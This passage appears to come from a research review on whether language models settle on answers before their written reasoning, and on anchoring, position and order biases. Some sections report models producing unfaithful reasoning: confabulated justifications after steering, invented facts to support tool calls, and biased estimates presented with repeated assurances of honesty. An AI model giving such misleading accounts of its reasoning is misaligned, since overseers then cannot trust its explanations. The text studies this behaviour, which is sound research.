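The researchers also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. For each model and task, they took 50 questions the model had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or with a version that GPT-5 had subtly edited to support the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

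| Task | AUC of the early probe | Answers that changed without reasoning | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

A weak early probe does not show that the model needs its reasoning. The probes did worst on logic, and Cox and colleagues suggest this is because models work out those answers as they write. But three of the models kept at least 98% of their logic answers without any reasoning, even though their probes had an AUC of only about 0.7. A model may be able to work out an easy answer at the moment it has to give one.

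The anachronism results also show that an answer can be clearly encoded in a model and still be easy to change. The early probes were almost perfect, yet misleading reasoning changed most of the answers. This is the opposite of lock-in, because the original answers were right and the models changed them too easily.

Cox and colleagues applied the steering push at every token after the prompt, with α as high as 20 in either direction. Pushing along w changed more answers than pushing in a random direction. In the smaller models, random pushes also changed many answers, often close to half. Random pushes changed far fewer answers in the two largest models, so those models provide the clearest evidence that the direction itself mattered.

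The reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one example, a steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi was a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation. In other cases the model stated true facts and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the reasoning behind the changed answers into categories. In a random sample of 200 that Cox and colleagues used to check its consistency, it classed 47 as confabulation, 40 as true statements with a conclusion that did not follow, 108 as false statements that also failed to support their conclusion, and five as sound. More than half of the sample had both faults, which suggests that the push often damaged the tested model's reasoning in general.

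Even the confabulations may not be rationalizations. Steering may have changed what the model encoded about Messi as well as its answer. If so, the model could have reasoned from a false premise to the conclusion that followed from it, and the written reasoning would have helped produce the answer.

Cox and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b. The early probes were much weaker on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Even on anachronisms, steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write.

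### Deciding whether to call a tool

Two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, were easier to steer. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tested them on deciding whether to call a tool, an external function such as a weather lookup. The two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL, include requests that no available tool can fulfil.

Before the reasoning began, probes on the models' activations predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases. The probes became less accurate around the 5% mark of the reasoning, then recovered. Esakkiraja and colleagues think the reasoning introduces uncertainty, but the information may just have been harder to read from a single token at that point. Boppana and colleagues had that problem with their one-token probe on R1.

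The early prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. This is strong agreement, but the reasoning could still change a substantial minority of decisions.

The researchers then steered each model on 100 new examples in each direction. The paper's abstract puts the share of decisions that flipped at 7% to 79%, depending on the model and benchmark. The results with the strongest push were:

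| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling one | From not calling a tool to calling one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues used a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped no decisions. This is good evidence that the result depended on the direction of the push and not only on its size.

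After steering flipped a decision, the generated text often included a justification for the new one. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available function set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music. With steering, it wrote about the same problem, then chose to set the volume to 100.

Two language models acted as judges and compared the steered and unsteered responses. Among the When2Call cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, the judges agreed on how to classify 58. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call. The judges knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have influenced them. The choice of examples also matters, because when no tool fits a request or the user has left out a necessary detail, almost any argument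 for calling a tool has to invent something.

Steering in the other direction led to less invention. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, both judges classed 27 flips the same way, and 18 of these showed mainly extra hedging and repeated reconsideration. When one user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model kept returning to the fact that no state was given, until it decided to ask for more details.

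Another result suggests that reasoning may do more than defend a decision already made. When researchers steered Qwen3-4B most strongly towards calling a tool on When2Call, it changed its decision in 62% of cases when it reasoned first, but in only 29% when it did not. If reasoning made no difference to the decision, the two figures should be similar. The reasoning may have helped the steering change the decision. But the researchers steered the model throughout its response, so longer responses also received more steering.

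### A question with a catch

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) studies a mistake that models make without steering. A user who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Jo asked Qwen3-8B this question 210 times, with five sets of instructions and with its reasoning mode on or off. It recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation the other six times.

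Reasoning helped only slightly. With reasoning on, the model still recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled responses, depending on the instructions. In an earlier run, many responses hit a length limit before reaching an answer, which made reasoning look more helpful than it was.

The model also failed to use relevant facts it was given. One set of instructions included the fact that the car was in the user's driveway, but the model still usually recommended walking. In one chain of thought, it considered that the car might be "already parked near the car wash", but it recommended walking without ever working out where the car was.

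This looks like commitment to a wrong answer, but it could also be a failure to notice what the question requires. Jo looked for early commitment using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On activations from just before Qwen3-8B stated its recommendation, the oracle predicted "walk" in 15 of 22 responses, compared with 4 of 23 usable replies on activations from unrelated prompts.

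Those readings came after any reasoning that preceded the recommendation, so they provide little evidence about whether the model committed before reasoning. At the very start of the response, the oracle predicted "walk" in 6 of the 16 cases where the model later recommended walking. With so few cases, the difference from the unrelated prompts could easily be due to chance.

The oracle also did not reliably predict the answer. Just before the recommendation, it predicted "walk" in 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking and in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrides it late. The oracle's predictions may instead reflect a general association between short distances and walking.

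### Does steering show how models normally decide?

If steering changes a model's answer, the answer can depend on that direction in the model's activations, but it may normally depend on it much less. A clear test would need pushes of natural size, and the steering experiments used much larger ones. Esakkiraja and colleagues' strongest pushes were 12 times the average difference between the two decisions, and 30 times for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. Even their weakest push was four times that difference, and on When2Call it flipped only 3% to 16% of decisions when the models reasoned first.

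The effect of steering can depend heavily on the size of the push. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to put verbs in the past tense and a Llama model to translate English into Spanish. The pushes that worked were 77 and 26 times the typical natural change at the same point in the model. Pushes of natural size produced only about 1% to 2% of the intended effect. The study tested only one task and one layer per model, and neither task involved a chain of thought, but it shows why an answer that flips under a large push is weak evidence about normal behaviour.

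Strong steering can also put a model in an unnatural state. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues mathematically that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce. A model in such a state may behave in ways it never would when answering an ordinary question.

Another problem, which Cox and colleagues acknowledge, is that they were still steering the model when it wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed that answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. *What's the plan?* (2026) uses a cleaner design with rhyming couplets. Steering only at the end of the first line could change the second line's rhyme, so the effect had to carry through the words in between.

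A failed attempt at steering is not conclusive either. In his addition experiments, Dalton could read from the activations whether a column needed a carried digit, but steering along the probe's direction worked no better than steering in unrelated directions. He points out that the model may still use the information in some other form.

Shih and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows what stronger evidence would look like. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves in a puzzle and write down the position after each move. They then changed the model's internal record of one position without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered position in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after similar control edits. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match. This shows that the model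 was using the altered position to calculate the next one, and that the edit had not just pushed it towards a particular output.

Researchers could test early answers in a similar way by taking activations from a question that the model naturally answers "yes" and inserting them just before its reasoning on a comparable question that it answers "no". They would then let the model reason and answer without further intervention. If it often answered "yes", that would be much better evidence that models normally decide before they reason.

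Some evidence comes from unsteered models. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as an expert's supposed answer. Before any reasoning, their probes predicted whether the model would switch to the hinted option with AUCs between 0.65 and 0.82, well above chance but far from certain. The probes may have detected that the model was unsure and therefore easy to sway, rather than that it had already decided.

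### From two options to an open-ended diagnosis

The steering experiments and the car-wash question all gave models a choice of two options, and many of the yes-or-no questions were easy enough to answer without reasoning. Harder problems can give different results. Garcia found that the right answer to arithmetic word problems was almost never available early. Mirtaheri and Belkin used questions with four or five options, but their hints supplied the candidate answer.

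Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe at the end of the response distinguished these errors from others with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. A probe at the end of the prompt was only 54.4% accurate, close to chance. None of the 29 ways Liu tried to steer the model reliably improved its accuracy. Although the probes were used to identify a type of error rather than the coming answer, the results suggest that these mistakes arose while the model was writing.

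An open-ended diagnosis is harder to probe because there are hundreds of possible answers and a doctor may consider several at once, which a single yes-or-no direction cannot represent. Researchers would need probes that estimate how strongly the model favors each of many diagnoses and that still work on cases unlike the training cases. They would also need to compare cases with similar symptoms in which the model reached different diagnoses. Otherwise, a probe might detect only the symptoms, much as the X-ray probe detected chest drains.

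Activation oracles could in principle avoid the need for a fixed list of answers, but Jo's results are discouraging. Jo tested an oracle on 16 responses that recommended walking. It identified the recommendation 11 times when asked whether the model would say "walk" or "drive", but only twice when asked what answer the model was going to give, even though the activations came from the words of the recommendation itself.

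Finally, a diagnosis usually develops as new findings arrive, but the models in these experiments had the whole question from the start. To connect an early answer to lock-in, researchers would have to identify which diagnosis the model favours before it reasons, then give the model a finding that counts against it. They could then weaken the early signal by a natural amount and see whether the model revises its diagnosis more appropriately.

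## Does a first guess bend the reasoning that follows?

A model that can guess an answer before it reasons may still reason fairly afterwards. Researchers have tested this by comparing models' first guesses with the reasoning they then write, and found two opposite effects. Sometimes a model argues for its guess and keeps it. At other times it works out a better answer but checks that answer repeatedly because it differs from the guess.

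A model that keeps its first guess may be locked in, unless the evidence justifies the guess. Redundant re-checking, or over-checking, means continuing to check when doing so no longer changes the answer. It wastes time and may show that the guess still influences the model's reasoning, but it isn't lock-in if the model has abandoned the guess.

### Strong beliefs and one-sided reasoning

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split a chain of thought into two stages, writing a rationale and using it to choose an answer:

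P(rationale and answer | question) = P(rationale | question) × P(answer | question and rationale)

A first guess could distort either stage. Wan and colleagues measured the guess by recording the probability a model gave each multiple-choice option when it answered without reasoning. They called its belief strong if most of the probability was on one option. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, three small models that are not reasoning models.

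The main analysis of the first stage used Mistral on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. When Mistral's belief was strong, it wrote shorter rationales, with more support for one answer and less argument against the others. These rationales were also more likely to support its original guess. This resembles premature closure, although a short explanation is reasonable when a question is easy. More worryingly, Mistral tended to keep wrong answers it believed strongly.

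For the second stage, Wan and colleagues gave one model a rationale, written by another model, for an answer that differed from the first model's guess. The first model adopted the rationale's answer in 38% to 51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57% to 83% when it was weak. This difference alone doesn't show lock-in, because by Bayes' rule a stronger belief should take more evidence to overturn. The test also didn't measure whether the rationale's answer was right.

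The accuracy figures are more suggestive. Mistral, which held the strongest beliefs, scored 71% on CommonsenseQA without reasoning and 69% with it, while OLMo2 improved from 62% to 77%. But with only three models, other differences between them could explain the gap in improvement.

A verdict can also affect how a model describes the evidence. *DERELAB* (2026) tests whether models can tell when new information weakens a conclusion. Models normally said first whether the conclusion still held, then what effect the new information had. When six open models, including Qwen3-32B and several versions of Gemma 4, answered in the reverse order, some became worse at identifying the effect, which suggests that they had been inferring it from their verdict. But in the original order, one model was less likely to recognize that the information weakened the conclusion if it had already said the conclusion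 still held. The benchmark's overall measure of bias didn't fall for any of the six models when the order changed, so giving the verdict first was not the main cause of the bias.

### When the reasoning contradicts the guess

DeepSeek-R1's immediate guess is that the letter "r" appears twice in "strawberry". When it reasons, it spells out the word and counts three, but then writes that it might be making a mistake and starts again. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The First Impression Problem* that the conflict between the guess and the count causes this extra checking.

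Dang and colleagues made three reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answer after reasoning. The tasks were counting letters, solving logic puzzles and answering problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. The reasoning was 21% to 43% longer in the half of the questions where the guesses and final answer differed most than in the other half. In the cases where they measured how much a model wrote before it first reached an answer, the amount hardly varied, so most of the extra text came after that first answer.

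The models were not locked in to most of these guesses. On letter-counting questions in Chinese, R1's most common guess was right 56% of the time, but its answer after reasoning was right 99% of the time.

Dang and colleagues ran two experiments on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs to test whether the guess was the cause. In one, they deleted the question as soon as the model reached an answer, then let it continue. After that point the model wrote 31% to 53% less than it otherwise did, and its accuracy changed little on most tasks. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 37% to 47%, but that is only three more problems out of 30.

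Deleting the question also removes information the model needs for a proper check, so shorter reasoning alone does not show that the guess was responsible. The gap between high-conflict and low-conflict questions is more informative. On AIME 2024, deleting the question reduced this gap from 43% to 12.5%, as expected if rereading the question revived the guess.

In the other experiment, they used training to change the model's initial guesses. For 500 letter-counting questions on which the guesses were close to the final answers, they trained the model on statements that gave wrong counts for the words in those questions. Its reasoning became 28% longer than that of a control model trained on unrelated false statements, and its accuracy was 83% instead of 90%. For another 500 questions with poor initial guesses, training on the right counts made the reasoning 31% shorter and raised accuracy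 from 67% to 77%.

This is good causal evidence that a wrong guess prolongs reasoning. The lower accuracy also suggests that the model sometimes accepted the planted guess, even though it could count the letters itself. That would be closer to lock-in, but it affected only a small share of the questions.

### The cost of a wrong first step

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, conclude that researchers have overestimated how well reasoning models correct themselves. They sampled 64 reasoning chains for each of 60 AIME problems and forced an answer after the first step, which ended where the model switched to a new line of thought. They excluded problems the model always or never solved. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, final accuracy was 40% lower when the answer after the first step was wrong. The correlation between early and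 final correctness was 0.60.

A wrong forced answer at that point may only mean that the model has not finished its calculation, as in Dalton's additions. The chains with a correct early answer may also have come from easier problems. Liao and colleagues sorted the problems into three levels of difficulty and found a gap at each level, but the levels were broad.

They therefore also planted errors. They took the summary of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that announced the answer, and gave the rest to the model as its first step. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Both versions ended with "Alternatively", a cue for the model to try another approach.

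| Model | Final accuracy, correct first step | Final accuracy, altered first step |
|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 95% | 64% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 95% | 29% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 100% | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 37% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 75% |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 79% |

In the altered version, the surrounding argument was still correct and contradicted the planted number. A model that kept the number did so despite contrary evidence in its context, which resembles lock-in. But it may simply have copied the number, as Garcia's small models did with a wrong last line. The three largest models recovered in at least three quarters of cases, so the result supports a pessimistic view of small models much more than of large ones. The 1.5B model recovered more than twice as often as the 7B model, however, so size was not the only factor.

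Other experiments suggest that a chain becomes hard to rescue at some point after the first step. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed chains from just before their first error, and some of the new attempts succeeded, so those chains were not bound to fail from the start. The result does not show that a model can recover once it has made the error.

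*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) comes closer to testing that. The researchers cut Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at AIME 2026 problems at ten evenly spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each. In the chains the paper shows, the model often succeeded from the early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. This drop may be the wrong-answer counterpart of the abrupt commitment that Scalena and colleagues found in chains where reasoning helped.

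How well models recover also depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), reasoning models reached the right answer after a detected failure two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models, but only on tasks that required step-by-step computation. On tasks that depended mostly on recognizing patterns, reasoning helped little or lowered accuracy.

### Escaping another model's mistake

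Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, tested whether one model could recover from another's bad start. They cut off the first model's reasoning at a point where it answered wrongly if forced to answer, then gave the partial reasoning to a second, usually stronger model as if that model had written it. The second model either had to answer immediately or could continue reasoning first. The models were three sizes of Qwen3 and two of gpt-oss. The table gives the range across model pairs on GPQA-Diamond's science questions.

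| Share of the wrong chain supplied | When the second model answered | Answered correctly | Repeated the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | At once | 21–34% | 28–51% |
| 20% | After more reasoning | 43–68% | 15–33% |
| 80% | At once | 16–25% | 50–66% |
| 80% | After more reasoning | 26–50% | 30–57% |

Further reasoning clearly helped, so the second model did more than justify the answer it was given. It still repeated the wrong answer quite often, especially after reading most of the chain. Results were similar on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of over 12,000 questions.

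Ballon and colleagues call the last column the anchoring rate, but it overstates the influence of the supplied text. Some of the repeated answers are mistakes the second model would have made anyway, since both models may be prone to choosing the same wrong option. The drop in recovery between the 20% and 80% cuts is also partly a selection effect, because a question the first model still gets wrong after 80% of its reasoning is probably harder than one it gets wrong after 20%.

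### Right answers that later reasoning spoils

Reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ballon and colleagues compared each model's answers before and after reasoning and found that 7% to 11% of answers on GPQA-Diamond and 4% to 5% on MMLU-Pro changed from right to wrong. More answers changed from wrong to right, so reasoning still raised overall accuracy.

Some researchers use the term "fragile correctness" for the state before such a loss, when the model favours the right answer but further reasoning is likely to lead it to a different one. This would be the opposite of lock-in, because the model gives up a good answer too easily. But many of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models got 31% to 42% of the GPQA-Diamond questions right before reasoning, and guessing among four options would get 25%. Qwen3-8B also lost answers because, late in its reasoning,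 it often wrote a formatting command that made it favour option A.

To distinguish fragile correctness from luck, researchers could stop a chain where the model gives the right answer with high confidence, then sample many continuations from that point. If most of them reach a wrong answer, the further reasoning is leading the model away from the right one.

Ballon and colleagues found that models' confidence rose during reasoning whether their answers were right or wrong. On MMLU-Pro, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank for most models. A model can therefore become more confident in a wrong answer simply by continuing to reason, which is a warning sign of lock-in.

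### Opposite questions, same answer

Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, correctly explaining that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

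Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for such contradictions in 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. They asked each question ten times and flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.
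- The version it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against this lean.

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 0.04% |

The reasoning models did much better, but more reasoning did not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate rose slightly when its reasoning limit was raised from 1,024 tokens to 64,000. It often declined to answer for lack of information under the smaller limit, but sometimes invented reasons to say "yes" or "no" under the larger one.

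Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the flagged pairs as rationalization, but acknowledge that rewording a question may instead change which facts a model recalls, and that the model may then reason honestly from those facts. In the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, about half of the pairs differed only in the facts cited. This explanation could therefore account for many of the pairs, but not for the 18% in which the model cited the same facts and changed only its argument.

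Even in those cases, the model's lean towards "yes" or "no" came from the type of question, so it may not have been defending a hypothesis about rivers or salt flats. These cases are evidence that an answer can shape the argument for it, but not that the model held on to a first hypothesis despite contrary evidence.

### Newer models and unwelcome estimates

Earlier tests for rationalization often planted a hint in the question and checked whether the model followed it without saying so. They have become less useful because recent models often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models a reason to prefer one answer. The models had to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would lead to a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side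 would lead to a donation to a bad one. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was mentioned, so an unbiased model should have landed on each side about half the time.

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the good side in about 90% of cases, and GPT-5.6 did so in 58%. In one example, Opus 4.6 needed an estimate under 40 million. A summary of its reasoning shows estimates of 54, 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, with repeated assurances that it was being honest. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 more often admitted that they were aiming for the good cause. Contradictory answers to reversed questions had become rare in the best models by 2025, but newer models still produce biased reasoning when they have a motive.

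Most models reasoned longer and made more estimates when their first estimate fell on the bad side. With reasoning set to maximum, Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92% of cases when it started there, and in 48% when it started on the bad side. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model anchors on its first estimate. That may partly explain the gap, but an honest first estimate should predict the final one even without anchoring.

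The model seems to have examined first estimates more critically when they went against its preferred conclusion, and to have stopped reasoning sooner when they supported it. It switched sides after about half of the unfavorable estimates but only about 8% of the favorable ones. Lock-in to the first estimate alone would have made these rates equal.

This also makes the length of a reasoning chain hard to interpret. In most models, longer chains were less biased, but this was partly because the models reasoned for longer after an unwelcome first estimate. Raising a model's reasoning effort reduced the bias, which is better evidence that extra reasoning can help.

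### Which findings show lock-in?

Dang and colleagues found the clearest evidence of over-checking, which is that a model kept reasoning after it had already reached an answer. Similarly, Liao and colleagues found that when the first step was enough to give the right answer, the model wrote about as much afterward as it did after a wrong first step.

The evidence for lock-in is weaker. The best candidates are the altered solutions, where models kept a number that contradicted the surrounding argument, and the letter-counting errors that followed training on false counts. In both cases the researchers had planted the wrong answer, so neither shows how often models lock in to their own guesses. Wan and colleagues studied models' own guesses but had no standard for how firmly the models should have held them. The giraffe estimates show that models check answers in a biased way, which can protect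 a first guess or overturn it, depending on which answer the bias favors.

A single chain can also contain both problems. A model might return to a bad guess several times, write "wait" each time, and finally adopt it, so researchers need to track the answer as well as the amount of checking.

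## Do anchors and the order of information change a model's answer?

An irrelevant number in a question shifts language models' estimates towards it, and in a test of seven models, longer reasoning did not reliably reduce this effect. Models also often reach a different diagnosis when the same findings are given in a different order, and they do much worse when a user explains a task over several messages instead of one. But the order of the options now makes little difference to the strongest models on a standard English multiple-choice test.

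Researchers often group these effects together, but they bear on lock-in to different degrees.

| What researchers change | What stays the same | What a changed answer may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant number in the question | All the relevant facts | Anchoring on something that is not a hypothesis |
| The order of the answer options | The question and the options | Sensitivity to format |
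| The order of the findings | The findings | An order effect, which could come from lock-in |
| The number of messages | The user's information | Reliance on earlier answers, or forgetting |

A model that receives findings one at a time, or over several messages, can form a hypothesis before it has all the evidence. Adding a number to the prompt or moving an answer option tests only whether an irrelevant change can sway the answer.

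### Irrelevant numbers

In 2023, Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 classic puzzles from psychology and found several human-like errors. The same year, Hagendorff and colleagues reported that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models had weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT. Later surveys covered more biases and more models. Knipper and colleagues tested eight biases in 2025 and found answers consistent with a human bias in 18% to 57% of cases. Kraishan's *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews this history and reports an experiment that varied how long a model reasoned, which the earlier surveys had not done.

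Kraishan took 30 management scenarios from an existing benchmark, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version containing a trigger for the bias, such as an irrelevant number. The model answered by choosing from 7 or 11 numbered options. Seven models from four families answered each version ten times at each reasoning limit, which took 12,350 calls in total. The bias score was:

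s = k × (T − C) / (n − 1)

T is the average option number the model chose with the trigger, C is the average without it, and n is the number of options. The benchmark sets k to 1 or −1 so that a positive score means the answer shifted in the direction expected of people. If a number moves the average choice from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale and k is 1, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

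| Bias | Average score | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing (gains or losses in the wording) | −0.336 | .010 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Escalation of commitment (sticking with an earlier decision) | −0.070 | .197 |
| Availability (relying on what comes easily to mind) | −0.035 | .256 |

Anchoring was the only bias that had the same direction in the models as in humans. It appeared in all seven models, with average scores from 0.11 to 0.20. The standardized effect size, d, was 1.89, so the average score was almost twice the standard deviation of the scores.

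Confirmation bias and escalation of commitment are closer to lock-in. All seven models leaned away from the human pattern on both, but with only five scenarios per bias, neither result was statistically reliable. The escalation scenarios also supply the earlier decision, so a model that abandons it is not giving up its own hypothesis.

More reasoning did not clearly reduce bias. Kraishan set limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, but the models' token use did not always track the limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at each of them, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the 1,024 limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used, and found no reliable decline in any model as token use rose. The average size of the six kinds of bias was 0.031 higher in reasoning models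 than in similar models without reasoning, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

These results cover a narrow range of reasoning lengths, from zero to about 3,400 tokens, and they are weaker evidence about anchoring alone than about the six biases together. Because the model partly decides how many tokens it uses, a link between reasoning length and bias may not be causal, as in Betley and colleagues' donation experiment.

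Kraishan also tested adding a line to the anchoring questions that told the model to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Five scenarios are too few to establish that the effect is real, because all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time by chance. The average reduction was 0.015, less than a tenth of the anchoring effect, so the instruction would remove little of the anchoring even if the effect is real.

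### The order of answer options

Written reasoning usually makes models less sensitive to the order of options, but not always. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest tests in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave eight models the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and put the right answer first in every question, then second, third and fourth. They measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

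The gap for Qwen3-1.7B was 15.3 percentage points when it answered directly and 5.1 when it reasoned first. Reasoning also narrowed the gap in five of the other models, including DeepSeek-V4, where it fell from 8.1 to 1.5. But GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points either way, and DeepSeek-V3.2's widened from 1.6 to 3.4 with reasoning. The gaps were often larger in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's was 20.8 points even with reasoning.

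Li and colleagues then turned on the "thinking" mode of the two DeepSeek models, which produces much longer reasoning. V3.2 became more even across positions, while V4 was already so even that it had little room to improve. They conclude that thinking models are nearly immune to position bias, but they tested only two models from one developer, which is little evidence for such a broad claim.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, instead asked models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. These questions have no right answer. Moving an investment within the list could change how much a model favoured it, but this affected the choice only when the investments were nearly equal in appeal. The models had to reply with a single token, so they could not write out any reasoning. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*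 (2025) also reports position bias in reasoning models that compare other models' answers.

Question difficulty may also help explain why these results differ. If a question is easy for a model, it will choose the right option wherever that option appears, so position matters mainly when the model is uncertain. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested four models with every possible order of the options and could detect a bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. The best models score above that range on MMLU, so their even results there could hide a bias that would show up on harder questions or in choices with no right answer. Reasoning may also reduce the measured bias simply by helping the model get more questions right.

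These experiments matter for measuring lock-in because a model that tends to choose option A may appear locked in to a hypothesis when it is responding to the label. Researchers who use multiple-choice questions need to shuffle the options to rule this out. None of the experiments tests how a model treats its own first hypothesis.

Moving a whole document is a slightly different test, since the model may fail to find the evidence. Li and colleagues gave models 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 to 6.8 points without thinking mode. Most models did best when the document was near the start or end. Thinking mode again made the DeepSeek models' results vary less with position.

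To find out why, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking mode than without it. Without thinking, the model failed to compare contradictory documents in 38% of these cases and missed the most relevant document in 28%. Longer reasoning seems to have helped the model weigh evidence as well as find it.

But a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on position among 20 documents may still be affected by position in a longer text. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested models on mathematics and science questions surrounded by up to 64,000 tokens of other material. Moving the question from the end to the middle sharply reduced some models' accuracy, by as much as 94 percentage points on grade-school mathematics.

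### The order of the evidence

The clearest sign that models can give too much weight to early findings comes from GPT-4, an older model. In *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (NEJM AI), Wang and Redelmeier (2024) used short clinical cases to test it for ten biases. Each case had two versions with the same facts, and GPT-4 answered both as each of 500 imaginary clinicians, who differed in specialty, experience and other traits.

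One case described a patient who was coughing up blood and had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 included pulmonary embolism among the possible diagnoses 100% of the time when the description mentioned the blood first, but only 26% of the time when it mentioned the lung disease first. The order changed which diagnoses GPT-4 considered, so this is more like premature closure than a small error in probability.

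Some sensitivity to order may be reasonable, because people usually begin with their most important complaint, and a model could treat the first symptom as a sign of what troubles the patient most. But that would hardly justify leaving out a dangerous condition in three quarters of answers. The 500 clinicians all answered the same case, so their answers are weaker evidence than the same number of answers spread across many cases would be.

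GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases. It recommended lung surgery in 75% of answers when the case gave survival rates and in 12% when it gave the equivalent death rates. This 63-point gap is larger than the 34-point gap found in earlier studies of physicians. But GPT-4 accounted almost perfectly for a disease's frequency when interpreting a test, which doctors often find hard. Gemini 1.0 Pro had a different set of biases, and its answers to the surgery question did not change with the wording, so other models, especially newer ones, may not share GPT-4's errors.

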